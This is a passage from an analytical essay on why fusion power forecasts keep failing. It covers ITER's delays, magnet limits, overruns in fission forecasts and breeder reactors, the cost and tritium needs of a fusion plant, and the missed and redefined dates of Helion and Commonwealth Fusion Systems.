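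0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

Finishing one machine early seldom makes up for finishing another late. A team that has planned its budget and hiring around a certain year can't easily start the next machine sooner, but it has to wait if the previous one is late.

The same arithmetic applies within ITER. If seven members must each deliver an essential part, and each has a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time, the chance that all seven parts arrive on time is only 48 per cent.

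Fission's developers could often try several designs at once and needed only one to succeed. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission started a five-year programme to build five different kinds of reactor, and four of them were running by the end of 1957. In 1958 a hole opened in the core tank of one of the four, which used uranium dissolved in liquid, but this did not delay the water-cooled reactor at Shippingport. If five independent projects each have an even chance of finishing on time, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will.

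Magnetic fusion had no such safeguard after the 1990s. In 1991 the US Department of Energy was already asking its advisers how to fill the gap between the end of TFTR, the Princeton tokamak, and the start of ITER, according to FEAC (1992). TFTR closed in 1997, and on ITER's present schedule the gap will last 37 years.

### Overruns in other large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford has collected the results of more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule. Nuclear power stations cost on average 120 per cent more than planned, after adjusting for inflation, while solar farms cost only 1 per cent more. In 2014, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues found similar cost overruns in 180 fission reactors, which on average cost 117 per cent more and took 64 per cent longer to build than planned.

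Applying that average to ITER in 2006 would have stretched its planned ten years to about sixteen and put first operation in 2022 or 2023. That forecast would have been much better than 2016 but still more than a decade too early. The fission figures come mostly from kinds of plant that engineers had built before, so they are an optimistic guide to the first machine of its type.

Flyvbjerg thinks solar farms do well because they consist of many identical panels, so builders improve through repetition. ITER's recent progress fits this explanation. Its nine modules are nearly alike, and the organisation says each lift has made the next one faster and more predictable. Flyvbjerg also advises planners to think slowly and then build fast. ITER's partners spent thirteen years on design before 2001, but engineers were still designing some systems in 2026.

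However, ordinary overruns can't explain fusion's whole record. A reactor that takes 64 per cent longer than planned still gets built, and fission stations supplied grids for decades despite being finished late.

### Could the machines have been smaller?

Defenders of large tokamaks reply that the magnets of the time left them little choice. Apart from enlarging the plasma, the main way to improve a tokamak is to strengthen its magnetic field, and the benefit is large:

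fusion power per cubic metre ∝ β² × B⁴

Here B is the magnetic field and β is the plasma's pressure as a fraction of the field's pressure, which instabilities limit to a few per cent. If β stays the same, doubling the field gives sixteen times the power from the same volume. But it also quadruples the force on the coils, and a superconductor stops superconducting if the field gets too strong. ITER's coils use niobium-tin, which can operate at about 12 tesla at the coil. The field weakens with distance from the centre of the ring, so it is only 5.3 tesla in the middle of the plasma.

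In the 1980s each of the four partners designed its own next machine. Spears and colleagues list how close each would have come to ignition according to two formulas for confinement, where 1 means that it would just ignite:

| Design | Ring radius | Field in the plasma | Ignition margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIBER (United States) | 3.0 m | 5.6 T | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| FER (Japan) | 4.4 m | 4.6 T | 0.81 to 1.06 |
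| NET (Europe) | 5.2 m | 5.0 T | 0.91 to 1.36 |
| OTR (Soviet Union) | 6.3 m | 5.8 T | 1.02 to 1.05 |

The smallest machine fell well short on both formulas, and only the largest passed both. With fields of around 5 tesla, keeping a plasma burning for minutes required a ring of roughly five or six metres.

A smaller machine was possible if it ran for only a few seconds. It could use copper coils, which can produce stronger fields than niobium-tin ones but overheat quickly and use a great deal of electricity. The Compact Ignition Tokamak, which the Department of Energy abandoned in 1989, would have worked this way. In 1998 American scientists again considered replacing ITER with several smaller machines, each aimed at one problem. A working group of the ITER partners replied in January 1999 that using several machines would delay the key demonstration "by 10 years or more" and raise the total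 cost. Its members had a stake in ITER, though eight of them came from the American programme. ITER has since been delayed by far more than ten years, but nobody knows whether the smaller machines would have done better.

Newer superconductors have changed the choice of machine size. Physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, but the materials are brittle ceramics, and manufacturers took decades to turn them into long, strong tape. In September 2021 MIT and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems ran a large coil of this tape at 20 tesla, and the company's SPARC tokamak depends on such magnets. Rafelski and Steinmetz argue that machines like SPARC don't need any results from ITER. ITER's designers couldn't have ordered those magnets in 2001, so critics can't fairly blame them for the size of the final design. Critics have a fairer case against the partners for the time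 spent on the eight-metre design, and for dividing the work among members who each kept control of their own money.

### How much of the lost time this explains

Most of the missed dates had nothing to do with ITER. Bhabha's twenty-year prediction expired in 1975, and the American promises of break-even in 1978 and 1980 failed before the Geneva summit that led to ITER. TFTR belonged to one country and started only eighteen months late, but its plasma fell short of break-even. NIF also belongs to one country and opened five years late, so a large machine can be delayed even without foreign partners.

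Sharing a machine among countries doesn't always cause long delays. JET, which European countries built together, started operating in 1983, about five years after construction began. Its governments had argued for two years over the site, but then they gave the project a common budget and let it buy its own parts, which ITER's members didn't do.

The explanation is much stronger for the period since the 1990s. ITER's first operation has slipped by 26 years since 1996. Eight of those years were added before the members signed the treaty, mostly because of the redesign and the choice of site. The other eighteen came afterwards, from manufacturing, repairs, regulation and unrealistic schedules. ITER hasn't produced a plasma yet, so poor plasma performance there didn't cause these delays, though doubts about ignition contributed to the United States' withdrawal in 1998.

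The partners shared ITER largely because none of them would pay for it alone, so small national budgets were partly to blame for its slow organisation. Even if ITER had started in 2008, engineers would have needed several years of results and perhaps another ten years to build a demonstration plant. The first magnetic fusion plant would then have arrived in the mid-2020s at the earliest, close to the 2025 date that American officials were aiming for in the early 1990s. ITER's delays could therefore explain most of the failure to meet that date, but they cannot explain the predictions that had already failed by 1985.

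## Would a working reactor have been worth buying?

Lawrence Lidsky warned in 1983 that nobody would want a fusion reactor even if physicists succeeded in making one. Fission offers a partial test of that warning. Fission reactors were supplying grids by the mid-1950s, and utilities later bought hundreds of them. But by 2000 the world had only about a tenth of the nuclear capacity that official forecasters had expected, and the reasons had little to do with physics.

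### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the best-known forecast about nuclear electricity in 1954. He told science writers that he expected their children to have electricity at home that was "too cheap to meter". In the same passage, he said he expected famine to end and people to live much longer.

Strauss did not say where the electricity would come from. Supporters of nuclear power have since argued that he meant fusion, because he championed the fusion programme and could not mention it while it was secret. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, says Strauss much more likely meant fission. Wellock found no sign in Strauss's papers that he had fusion in mind, and the rest of the speech was about fission. A few days later, when radio reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission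 reactors), Strauss repeated the phrase and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect and stressed the word "very".

The forecast was Strauss's own, and he told his audience that a serious government body ought not to make predictions. Utilities disliked the forecast, and the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still pay for the power station and the wires. The same objection applies to fusion, whose supporters often begin their case by citing its abundant fuel.

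### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the more modest goal of making nuclear power competitive by 1968 in the parts of the United States where fuel was expensive. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, note that cheap oil and coal had by then damaged Europe's hopes for nuclear power. American utilities were more willing to take a chance on it. The country's generating capacity more than quadrupled between 1955 and 1975, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, so utilities were used to needing all the capacity they built. In the first nine months of 1966 they announced more than 17,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, three times the total for 1965 and about half of the new steam capacity they planned (Resources for the Future's *Nuclear Reactions*).

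Forecasts of nuclear capacity rose with reactor orders. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, lists predictions of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980. The prediction made in 1962 was 40 gigawatts (GW). Predictions rose to 95 GW in 1966 and 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. In 1980 the country had a little over 50 GW. The oldest forecast was the closest, while the one from 1974, made only six years ahead, was about double the actual capacity.

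World forecasts for 2000 were much further out:

| Forecast | Made in | Capacity in 2000 (GW) | Multiple of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, maximum | September 1974 | 5,300 | 15 |
| IAEA, most likely | September 1974 | 3,600 | 10 |
| US Atomic Energy Commission | December 1974 | 2,450 to 3,950 | 7 to 11 |
| IAEA Bulletin | 1980 | 1,030 to 1,650 | 3 to 5 |
| Outcome | End of 2000 | 351 | – |

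The outcome comes from the IAEA's count of 438 operating plants, which supplied about 16 per cent of the world's electricity. Fission had become a large industry, but even the IAEA's 1980 forecast, the lowest in the table, was almost three times too high.

Goodman and Krymm had a respectable argument for the high figures. After the oil price quadrupled in 1973–74, they expected nuclear fuel to cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. Each kilowatt of nuclear capacity would save about $70 a year, enough to repay its higher construction cost within four years. On cost alone, almost every large new power station from 1980 onwards should have been nuclear. They recognised that financing and public opposition might cause trouble, and they admitted that earlier nuclear forecasts had been "a function of the optimism of the forecaster". Even so, nuclear power reached nearly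 40 per cent of the world's generating capacity in their reference case.

The oil shock also undermined the forecast by slowing the growth in demand. American energy use had been growing by 7 per cent a year, but growth slowed to 1 or 2 per cent, according to *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*. Over 25 years, demand grows more than fivefold at 7 per cent a year but only by about two thirds at 2 per cent, so most of the reactors in the forecasts would have had no customers. High interest rates further hurt plants that cost a lot to build and little to run.

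By the end of September 1974, the month of the IAEA's forecast, American utilities had already postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine (American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). The cancellations began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for ending the boom. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* counts 40 cancellations in the four years before the accident and 61 in the years after.

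Reactors also became more expensive as utilities built more of them. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost about three times their original estimates on average. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that France's later reactors cost more per kilowatt than its earlier ones, even though a single state utility built standard designs in series, which should have favoured falling costs. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) cites Grubler's result as an exception to the usual range for fission, a 2 to 15 per cent fall in costs each time the number of reactors doubled.

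Forecasters are hopeful about nuclear power again. The IAEA's high scenario would need 26 GW of new nuclear capacity a year, compared with an average of 5.9 GW over the preceding five years, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*.

### The breeder that nobody needed

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, a rare isotope. A breeder reactor turns the abundant uranium-238 into plutonium and can make more fuel than it burns. The Idaho reactor that lit four light bulbs in 1951 was a breeder, and it later proved that breeding was feasible. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission told President Kennedy that only breeders could "really solve the problem of adequate energy supply for future generations".

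According to a 1973 article in the IAEA's bulletin, breeders would make no commercial leap before 1985. In Goodman and Krymm's reference case, 856 GW of fast breeders would still be running by 2000 outside the centrally planned economies. Dittmar, a declared sceptic, found only two operating in 2009, with a combined capacity of 0.69 GW. France's Superphénix, the largest ever built, delivered 32.6 per cent of its potential output in its best year. Japan's Monju shut down after a sodium coolant leak in 1995. Germany completed the SNR-300 in 1985 but never started it. Russia's BN-600 ran well for decades, but its designers had intended it to consume more fuel than it made. India expected to start a breeder in 2011 and missed that date by more than a decade.

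Sodium coolant, which burns in air, caused many of the engineering problems, but the market for breeders had also disappeared. Goodman and Krymm had calculated that the forecast growth in nuclear power would nearly exhaust the known reserves of cheap uranium by 1990, which would have made breeders valuable. Instead, nuclear power grew far more slowly, uranium stayed plentiful, and utilities had little reason to pay for a more difficult reactor. In the United States, fear of spreading weapons material after India's 1974 nuclear test also helped end the main breeder project, at Clinch River in Tennessee.

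The breeder reactor is an uncomfortable precedent for fusion because advocates of both promised almost limitless fuel to customers who were spending most of their money on costs other than fuel.

### Darlington, 2026

Fission engineers still miss dates on new designs. At Darlington in Ontario, the provincially owned utility Ontario Power Generation is building the first of four BWRX-300s, small water-cooled reactors of 300 megawatts each. The utility had planned to finish the first by October 2030 for C$7.7 billion, including systems that all four will share. On 11 November 2026 it said the reactor would miss both targets, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026). It blamed unfinished engineering by the designer, GE Vernova Hitachi, whose spokesman also cited supply problems and inflation. A new estimate is due by mid-2027.

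When Saskatchewan chose the same design in 2022, people expected each reactor to cost C$2 billion to C$3 billion, according to Pipeline Online's *Ontario’s SMR project is over time and over budget* (2026).

The chain reaction in the new Darlington reactor is well understood. Engineers have been boiling water with uranium since the 1950s, and the design borrows from a larger reactor that American regulators have already certified. The utility is also skilled, having finished refurbishing the four old reactors on the neighbouring site in March 2026, ahead of schedule and below their C$12.8 billion budget (Ontario Power Generation's *OPG Reports 2026 First Quarter Financial Results* (2026)). The main difference between the two projects is that the utility's engineers knew the old reactors thoroughly, while the designers of the new one were still drawing it after construction had begun. The first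 fusion plant will be a much newer kind of machine than the new fission reactor.

### Why fission still found buyers

Fission's first customers hardly cared what the electricity cost. The US government wanted plutonium from Hanford, and Britain built Calder Hall mainly to produce plutonium too. The US Navy wanted submarines that could stay underwater for weeks, and it funded the development of the pressurised-water reactor, which made up about two thirds of the world's nuclear capacity by 2009.

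Shippingport began as a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When the Eisenhower administration decided that it would cost too much, the Atomic Energy Commission stripped out the naval features and turned it into a power station. Holl and colleagues report that some people had reservations about building a full-scale plant with no chance of producing electricity at an economic price. But Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, offered a free site and a turbine plant, agreed to run the station and buy its power, and contributed to the cost of the reactor. It could do this because a reactor replaces only the boiler in a power station, and Duquesne already knew how to run the rest.

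The government also removed much of the risk for the utilities that followed. It lent them fuel and charged only for what they burned. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of accident cover for each plant on top of what private insurers would provide. National pride helped too. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee argued in 1956 that losing the race for nuclear power to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic".

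A fusion plant could drive the same kind of turbine, so fusion shares that advantage, but it has had much less help from the military. The American weapons programme paid for the NIF laser to get data about weapons, not to generate electricity, and no navy can use a machine the size of ITER. Magnetic fusion has therefore had to rely on public research budgets through the long period in which military customers paid for fission.

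### What a plant needs besides a burning plasma

A power plant that burns deuterium and tritium has to make its own tritium. Each reaction releases 17.6 MeV, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, and uses up one tritium nucleus with a mass of 5.0 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. One gigawatt of fusion heat, sustained for a year, therefore burns 56 kilograms. A plant that delivers one gigawatt of electricity needs two or three times as much heat, and published figures for its tritium differ mostly because of the assumptions behind them:

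| Assumptions for a 1 GW electric plant | Tritium burned per year |
|---|---|
| Turns 35% of its heat into electricity and runs all year | 160 kg |
| Turns 40% into electricity | 140 kg |
| The same, counting all the extra heat that lithium-6 can release | 110 kg |
| The same, running for three quarters of the year | 83 kg |

Rafelski and Steinmetz give a figure of 160 kilograms of tritium. The world's civilian stock is only about 25 kilograms, much of it from Canadian heavy-water reactors such as those at Darlington, and about 5.5 per cent of it decays each year.

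The plant has to make its tritium with its own neutrons. Each reaction releases only one, which can turn one lithium-6 nucleus into a new tritium nucleus. That would be just enough if every neutron hit lithium, but some will hit steel or escape through the openings for heating and pumps. Engineers plan to make up the losses with materials such as beryllium or lead, which release two neutrons when a fast one strikes them. Rafelski and Steinmetz say a plant must breed at least 1.05 tritium nuclei for each one it burns. If a plant burning 160 kilograms a year bred only 0.95, it would have to buy at least 8 kilograms a year, about a third of the present world stock.

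Rafelski and Steinmetz accept that breeding tritium is scientifically possible, but they think doing it while capturing the neutrons' energy may be harder than scaling up today's experiments. They favour other kinds of fusion, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. But no fusion machine has ever bred the tritium it burned, so nobody can refute them with results.

The neutrons also wear out the plant. In fusion, the neutron carries about 80 per cent of the energy, whereas in fission a similar share goes into the two fragments, which stop inside the fuel and heat it. For the same amount of energy, fusion releases about four and a half times as many neutrons as fission, and each carries roughly seven times as much energy. They knock atoms out of place in the surrounding steel and produce helium inside it, making the steel swell and turn brittle. Engineers can't be sure how long a wall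 would last, because the United States stopped work on its main test facility in the early 1980s and nobody has built an equivalent.

The rest of the energy stays in the plasma at first and then leaves through its surface. In a plant with 2.9 GW of fusion power, that is nearly 600 MW, and in a tokamak much of it can land on a narrow strip of the wall. Superconducting magnets, which have to stay extremely cold, sit only a few feet from the plasma. Worn-out parts will be too radioactive for people to handle, so robots will have to replace them while the plant earns nothing.

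Laser fusion has a different maintenance problem. According to Böhnlein and colleagues, a power plant would need about 100 megajoules from each shot and 10 to 20 shots a second. NIF's record for a single shot is 8.6 megajoules. At ten shots a second, a plant running all year would use more than 300 million fuel targets.

### What fusion electricity might cost

Böhnlein and colleagues gathered 590 figures from 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024 and converted the costs to 2018 dollars. They fitted probability distributions to the construction and fixed running costs, then drew from those distributions 10,000 times to calculate the price at which a plant would cover its costs. They assumed a 7 per cent cost of capital and, for most magnetic plants, output at 75 per cent of the maximum.

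| Type of plant | Cost per megawatt-hour (2018 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Magnetic, first plant | $206.70 |
| Magnetic, tenth plant | $114.60 |
| Laser and other inertial, tenth plant | $110.30 |
| Magneto-inertial (a hybrid of the two), tenth plant | $143.90 |

Most of the first plant's $206.70 cost is for construction, and only about 12 cents is for fuel. Lowering the cost of capital to 3 or 5 per cent reduces the estimated costs by 19 to 38 per cent.

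Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so every figure is a designer's estimate, and the spread of results across the ten thousand draws mainly reflects how far designers disagree. Böhnlein and colleagues also left out decommissioning, waste and the replacement of major parts, partly to avoid counting some costs twice. Replacement could be expensive because neutrons damage the reactor wall.

The low cost of the tenth plant depends on how fast builders learn. The usual formula is:

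cost of plant n = cost of first plant × (1 − x)^d, where n = 2^d

Here x is the learning rate and d is the number of doublings. The tenth plant comes after 3.3 doublings. For magnetic fusion, published estimates imply an average learning rate of 19.5 per cent, which roughly halves the construction cost by the tenth plant. At fission's historical learning rates of 2 to 15 per cent, the tenth plant's electricity would cost about $130 to $195 instead of $115, and more if costs rose as they did in France.

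Böhnlein and colleagues call the implied learning rates infeasible, which is too strong for magnetic fusion because experts in a survey they cite considered rates of 8 to 20 per cent feasible. The 30 per cent rate for inertial fusion is more doubtful, because they had no published cost for a first inertial plant and instead added 30 per cent to the cost of a magnetic one.

Reliability matters as much as learning. If the tenth magnetic plant produced half of its maximum output instead of three quarters, its electricity would cost about $164. If it only matched Superphénix's best performance, its electricity would cost about $244.

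### Who would pay more for it

Supporters reply that the average cost of electricity is the wrong test. On a grid that runs mostly on wind and solar power, electricity can be nearly worthless on a sunny afternoon and very valuable during a windless winter week, when batteries run out. A low-carbon plant that runs in any weather can charge more during such weeks. Paz-Soldan adds that a fusion plant could be built almost anywhere and that data centres are pushing up demand. A few technology companies have agreed to buy power from fusion plants that haven't been built yet.

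This is a good argument for some fusion plants, but a plant that costs so much to build has to run nearly all the time, so it would also have to sell its power on bright afternoons. Fission already offers the same service. A 2023 analysis by Schwartz and colleagues found that fusion would have to be cheaper than fission to compete on a future American grid. Böhnlein and colleagues, who cite that analysis, consider this unlikely because fusion is more complex, and they want governments to concentrate on renewables.

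In 2025 Ontario approved C$20.9 billion for four small fission reactors, or about US$12,500 per kilowatt. The average estimate for a first magnetic fusion plant in Böhnlein and colleagues' collection is almost the same, at $12,592 per kilowatt in 2018 dollars, though inflation since then would raise it. Ontario had reasons besides electricity to buy, including a promise that 80 per cent of the spending would go to companies in the province. A government with similar motives might well order a first fusion plant at such a price if a working one were available.

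Nobody has been able to offer a working fusion reactor, so high prices can't be the direct reason that no fusion plant exists. Governments in the 1950s built fission stations they knew could not compete. Weak demand did slow fusion indirectly, because Congress lost interest in paying for the machines and materials tests when oil became cheap. But it doesn't explain why TFTR, which Congress funded, fell short of break-even. Cost and reliability are better reasons to doubt forecasts of how quickly fusion would spread after a first plant. Fission had its first plants by 1957, yet forecasters with almost twenty years of operating experience to study still overestimated its capacity in 2000 about tenfold.

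## Are the fusion companies' dates more reliable?

Private companies now set the earliest dates for fusion power. The American and British governments aim for a first plant in about 2040. Helion Energy, a company near Seattle, has a contract to start operating a plant for Microsoft by the end of 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of MIT, plans a plant in Virginia in the early 2030s.

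### The case for trusting them

CFS's magnets are strong enough for its SPARC tokamak to aim for about the same Q as ITER with a ring less than a third the radius of ITER's. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that engineers have tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets and found them practically identical. CFS also came close to keeping its date for the first large magnet. In March 2018, the company and MIT gave themselves about three years to develop one, and they tested it successfully in September 2021.

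Small machines let engineers learn faster. Helion has built seven prototypes, and its sixth, Trenta, fired 10,000 high-power pulses in two years. Princeton's larger TFTR took 18 years from the start of construction to its best result.

Investors also have a lot to lose if the dates are wrong. CFS raised $1.8 billion in 2021. It raised another $863 million in 2025 and $1 billion in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Some investors pay only for results. Helion (2021) announced $500 million at once and up to $1.7 billion more if it reached certain milestones. By September 2026 it had raised only $1.5 billion in total since 2013, including $465 million from a new round that June. Investors can therefore have released at most about a third of the milestone money, which suggests they took the conditions seriously.

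Helion also has an agreement with Microsoft that includes financial penalties if Helion fails to deliver, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. The penalties are better evidence of confidence than Microsoft's signature, because a buyer in such an agreement normally pays only for the electricity it receives. ANS's *Helion secures new licenses from Washington* (2026) reports that the state has licensed the plant, Orion, to handle radioactive materials. Helion has therefore satisfied the state about safety, but the licence is not evidence that Orion will produce electricity.

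### Promises that have come due

| Company and year | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri Alpha Energy (now TAE Technologies), 2000s | Commercial reactor | 2015 to 2020 | Missed |
| Helion, 2014 | Net energy gain | 2017 | Missed |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | Prototype of a compact reactor | 2019 | Missed |
| Helion, 2015 | 50-megawatt pilot plant | 2019 | Missed |
| Helion, 2016 | Net energy output | About 2018 | Missed |
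| Helion, 2018 | Break-even | 2021 | Missed |
| General Fusion, 2021 | Demonstration machine running in England | 2025 | Not built |
| Helion, 2021 | Net electricity from its Polaris prototype | 2024 | Missed |
| CFS, 2021 | Q above 1 in SPARC | 2025 | Missed |

Some of these promises are better documented than others. Lockheed, General Fusion and CFS announced their dates themselves, as Helion did in 2021. Tri Alpha was secretive, and its dates reached the public through the press. Helion's promises from 2014 to 2018 come from a list of press reports that a Reddit user compiled and SNS's *Profile on* (2025) reprinted. Only the 2014 entry quotes Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, who made his forecast conditional by beginning it with "If our physics holds".

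The table also over-represents failures, because people remember a reactor that missed its date better than a magnet that worked. Even so, the companies did no better than governments at predicting when a plasma would release more energy than it used. Their dates for hardware were more reliable than their dates for energy gain, as was also the case with TFTR.

Helion's forecasts have slipped particularly regularly. The company expected net energy in three years in 2014, in two years in 2015 and 2016, and in three years again in 2018 and 2021. Between 2014 and 2021, the predicted date moved from 2017 to 2024, an average of one year per year.

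An outsider could have doubted the 2018 date. *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019), a review of a US government research programme, reports that Helion's machine had reached a density of 8 × 10²² ions per cubic metre, a field of 8 tesla and a confinement time of 40 millionths of a second. A field of 8 tesla can hold a plasma of that density only if its ion and electron temperatures add up to about 2 keV or less. Even if the ions had all of that heat, the triple product would have been about 6 × 10¹⁸, and Helion would have had to raise it about 150-fold in under three years to reach the 10²¹ nominally needed for break-even.

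### How Helion's machine is supposed to work

Helion's design is very different from a tokamak. Its plasma is a field-reversed configuration, shaped like a smoke ring, in which currents inside the plasma create much of the magnetic field that holds it together. The machine forms one ring at each end and fires them at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour. The rings merge in the middle, and magnets squeeze the plasma until its nuclei fuse. The heated plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, which drives a current through the surrounding coils and back into the capacitors that powered the pulse.

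The design avoids the wasteful steam turbine, so it could produce net electricity at a much lower Q. If all the fusion energy stays in the plasma, the Q it needs is:

Q = 1 ÷ (heating efficiency × recovery efficiency) − 1

If heating is 90 per cent efficient and 95 per cent of the energy is recovered, a Q of 0.17 would be enough to break even. The required Q rises to 0.31 if recovery is 85 per cent and to 1.2 if it is 50 per cent. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that direct recovery is a "real advantage" if Helion can achieve it.

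The choice of fuel also matters, because the coils cannot recover the energy that neutrons carry away. With deuterium and tritium, the lowest Q in the example rises fivefold, to about 0.85. Helion therefore wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a reaction that releases most of its energy in charged particles but is much harder to achieve. Helium-3 is also extremely scarce, so Helion plans to make its own from deuterium reactions and decaying tritium.

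Helion (2026) announced in February that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees, about 13 keV, and produced measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium, both firsts for a private company. But TFTR ran more than three times hotter without reaching break-even. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025) extrapolates from older experiments to a Q of about 2 for a plasma compressed by a 20-tesla field, but Helion lists Polaris's peak field as just over 15 tesla.

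### From "net electricity" to "initial operations"

Helion has changed what it promises as well as its dates. In 2021 it said that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. The May 2023 announcement of the Microsoft deal mentioned only "the ability to produce electricity" in 2024. The goal is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", according to Helion's *Frequently asked questions*, last updated in May 2026.

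The new goal is far easier to reach. Helion will measure the energy in its capacitors before and after a pulse, and will succeed if it can show that fusion supplied some of the recovered energy. Suppose a pulse uses 50 megajoules and Polaris recovers 47, of which fusion supplied 0.01. Helion would have demonstrated electricity from fusion even though Polaris lost 3 megajoules.

Helion says that "net electricity" was poorly defined and "created more confusion than clarity". The complaint is fair, because the result depends on whether the calculation includes only the capacitors or also the pumps, cooling and computers. But Helion could have solved the problem by saying what it would count. Wurzel and Hsu had already defined engineering gain, and Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* uses their definition.

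The promise for Orion changed in a similar way:

| Date | What Helion said about Orion |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Online by 2028, then 50 megawatts or more after a year |
| July 2025 | On track to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028 |
| February 2026 | Still on schedule for "first electrons to the grid" in 2028 |
| Summer 2026 | Full power not before 2029 or 2030 |
| September 2026 | "Initial operations" beginning in 2028 |
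| November 2026 | Full power by the end of 2030 |

The first of these statements is from Helion (2023), the second from Helion (2025), and the third from Kirtley, speaking to Fortune (2026). *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, an Axios report by Neuhauser (2026), revealed that Helion had removed from its website a prediction of electricity by 2028. The website does not define "initial operations". Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year.

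Siebens's remark was a smaller retreat than it sounds. The 2023 announcement had allowed a year to build up to 50 megawatts, so full power was due in about 2029. It is now due by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). That delay of about a year would be modest for any new power plant. The change to the 2028 promise is larger, because Helion could connect Orion to the grid, run some pulses, and say it had begun initial operations without supplying Microsoft with any electricity.

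A forecaster can appear to be on time by keeping the predicted year but making the predicted event less ambitious. If Helion had kept its goal of net electricity from Polaris, it would have had to announce a new year for it, and anyone could have measured the delay. The old promise also still circulates. Later in September 2026, TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) still said that Helion planned to provide electricity to Microsoft by 2028.

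The 2028 date also depended on Helion's prototype, Polaris. In 2023 the company expected Polaris to produce electricity in 2024, four years before the plant was due to go online. In May 2026, with about two and a half years left, it still listed demonstrating electricity from fusion among its main remaining risks. Helion had started work on the Orion site in July 2025 without waiting for that result. The American planners of 1976 took the same risk when they scheduled their machines to overlap.

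### The physicists' objections

Two papers criticizing Helion's approach appeared in 2026. The French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas concluded that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Axios that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he said he leans pessimistic about every fusion company.

Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany and his colleagues examined a 2023 paper by Kirtley and Richard Milroy, a Helion scientist. Helion's projected gains depend on keeping the ions much hotter than the electrons. The magnets can hold only limited pressure, so pressure from the electrons leaves less for the ions, which are what fuse. Hot electrons also radiate energy away. Lackner's group argued that ordinary collisions pass heat from ions to electrons, which makes the requirements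 "much more demanding" than Helion's analysis suggested.

Helion replies that its pulses are too short for this to matter much, because it can produce fusion and recover the energy before the temperatures even out. It also cites projections that modern equipment could recover over 95 per cent of the electrical energy, far more than older machines did.

For deuterium at 10²³ nuclei per cubic metre, the peak density in the 20-tesla extrapolation, the standard collision formula predicts that the ions would share their heat with the electrons in about 0.15 milliseconds if the electrons are at 5 keV, and about 0.45 milliseconds at 10 keV. Helium-3 nuclei carry twice the charge and share their heat more than twice as fast. Helion says it needs to confine its plasma for hundreds of microseconds to a few milliseconds. The ions would therefore lose much of their temperature advantage over the electrons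 during all but the shortest pulses, which supports Lackner's argument. A faster pulse could still make the design work, and measuring both temperatures during a pulse would show whether it does.

John Slough, whose research led to Helion but who has since split with the company, has a different objection. He told Scientific American that firing the rings together so fast causes instabilities that lead to a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic field holding the plasma. Kirtley answered that Slough was using "dated" one-dimensional models and that many instabilities do not have time to grow. One-dimensional models have misled fusion researchers before, at Livermore, where they made laser fusion look too easy. Kirtley thinks they err in the opposite direction for his machine.

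Helion could settle much of the dispute by publishing its data, but it keeps a lot of it private, which Carter says makes it "hard to fully assess where they're headed". Investors may have seen more data than the public has, so their confidence is some evidence in Helion's favor, but Neuhauser found energy investors who shared the critics' doubts.

### SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has missed its dates too, but by less. When it raised $1.8 billion in December 2021, it expected SPARC to pass Q = 1 by 2025. By 2025 it was aiming for first plasma in 2026 and Q above 1 in 2027. In August 2026, Shankland wrote that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". That month the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

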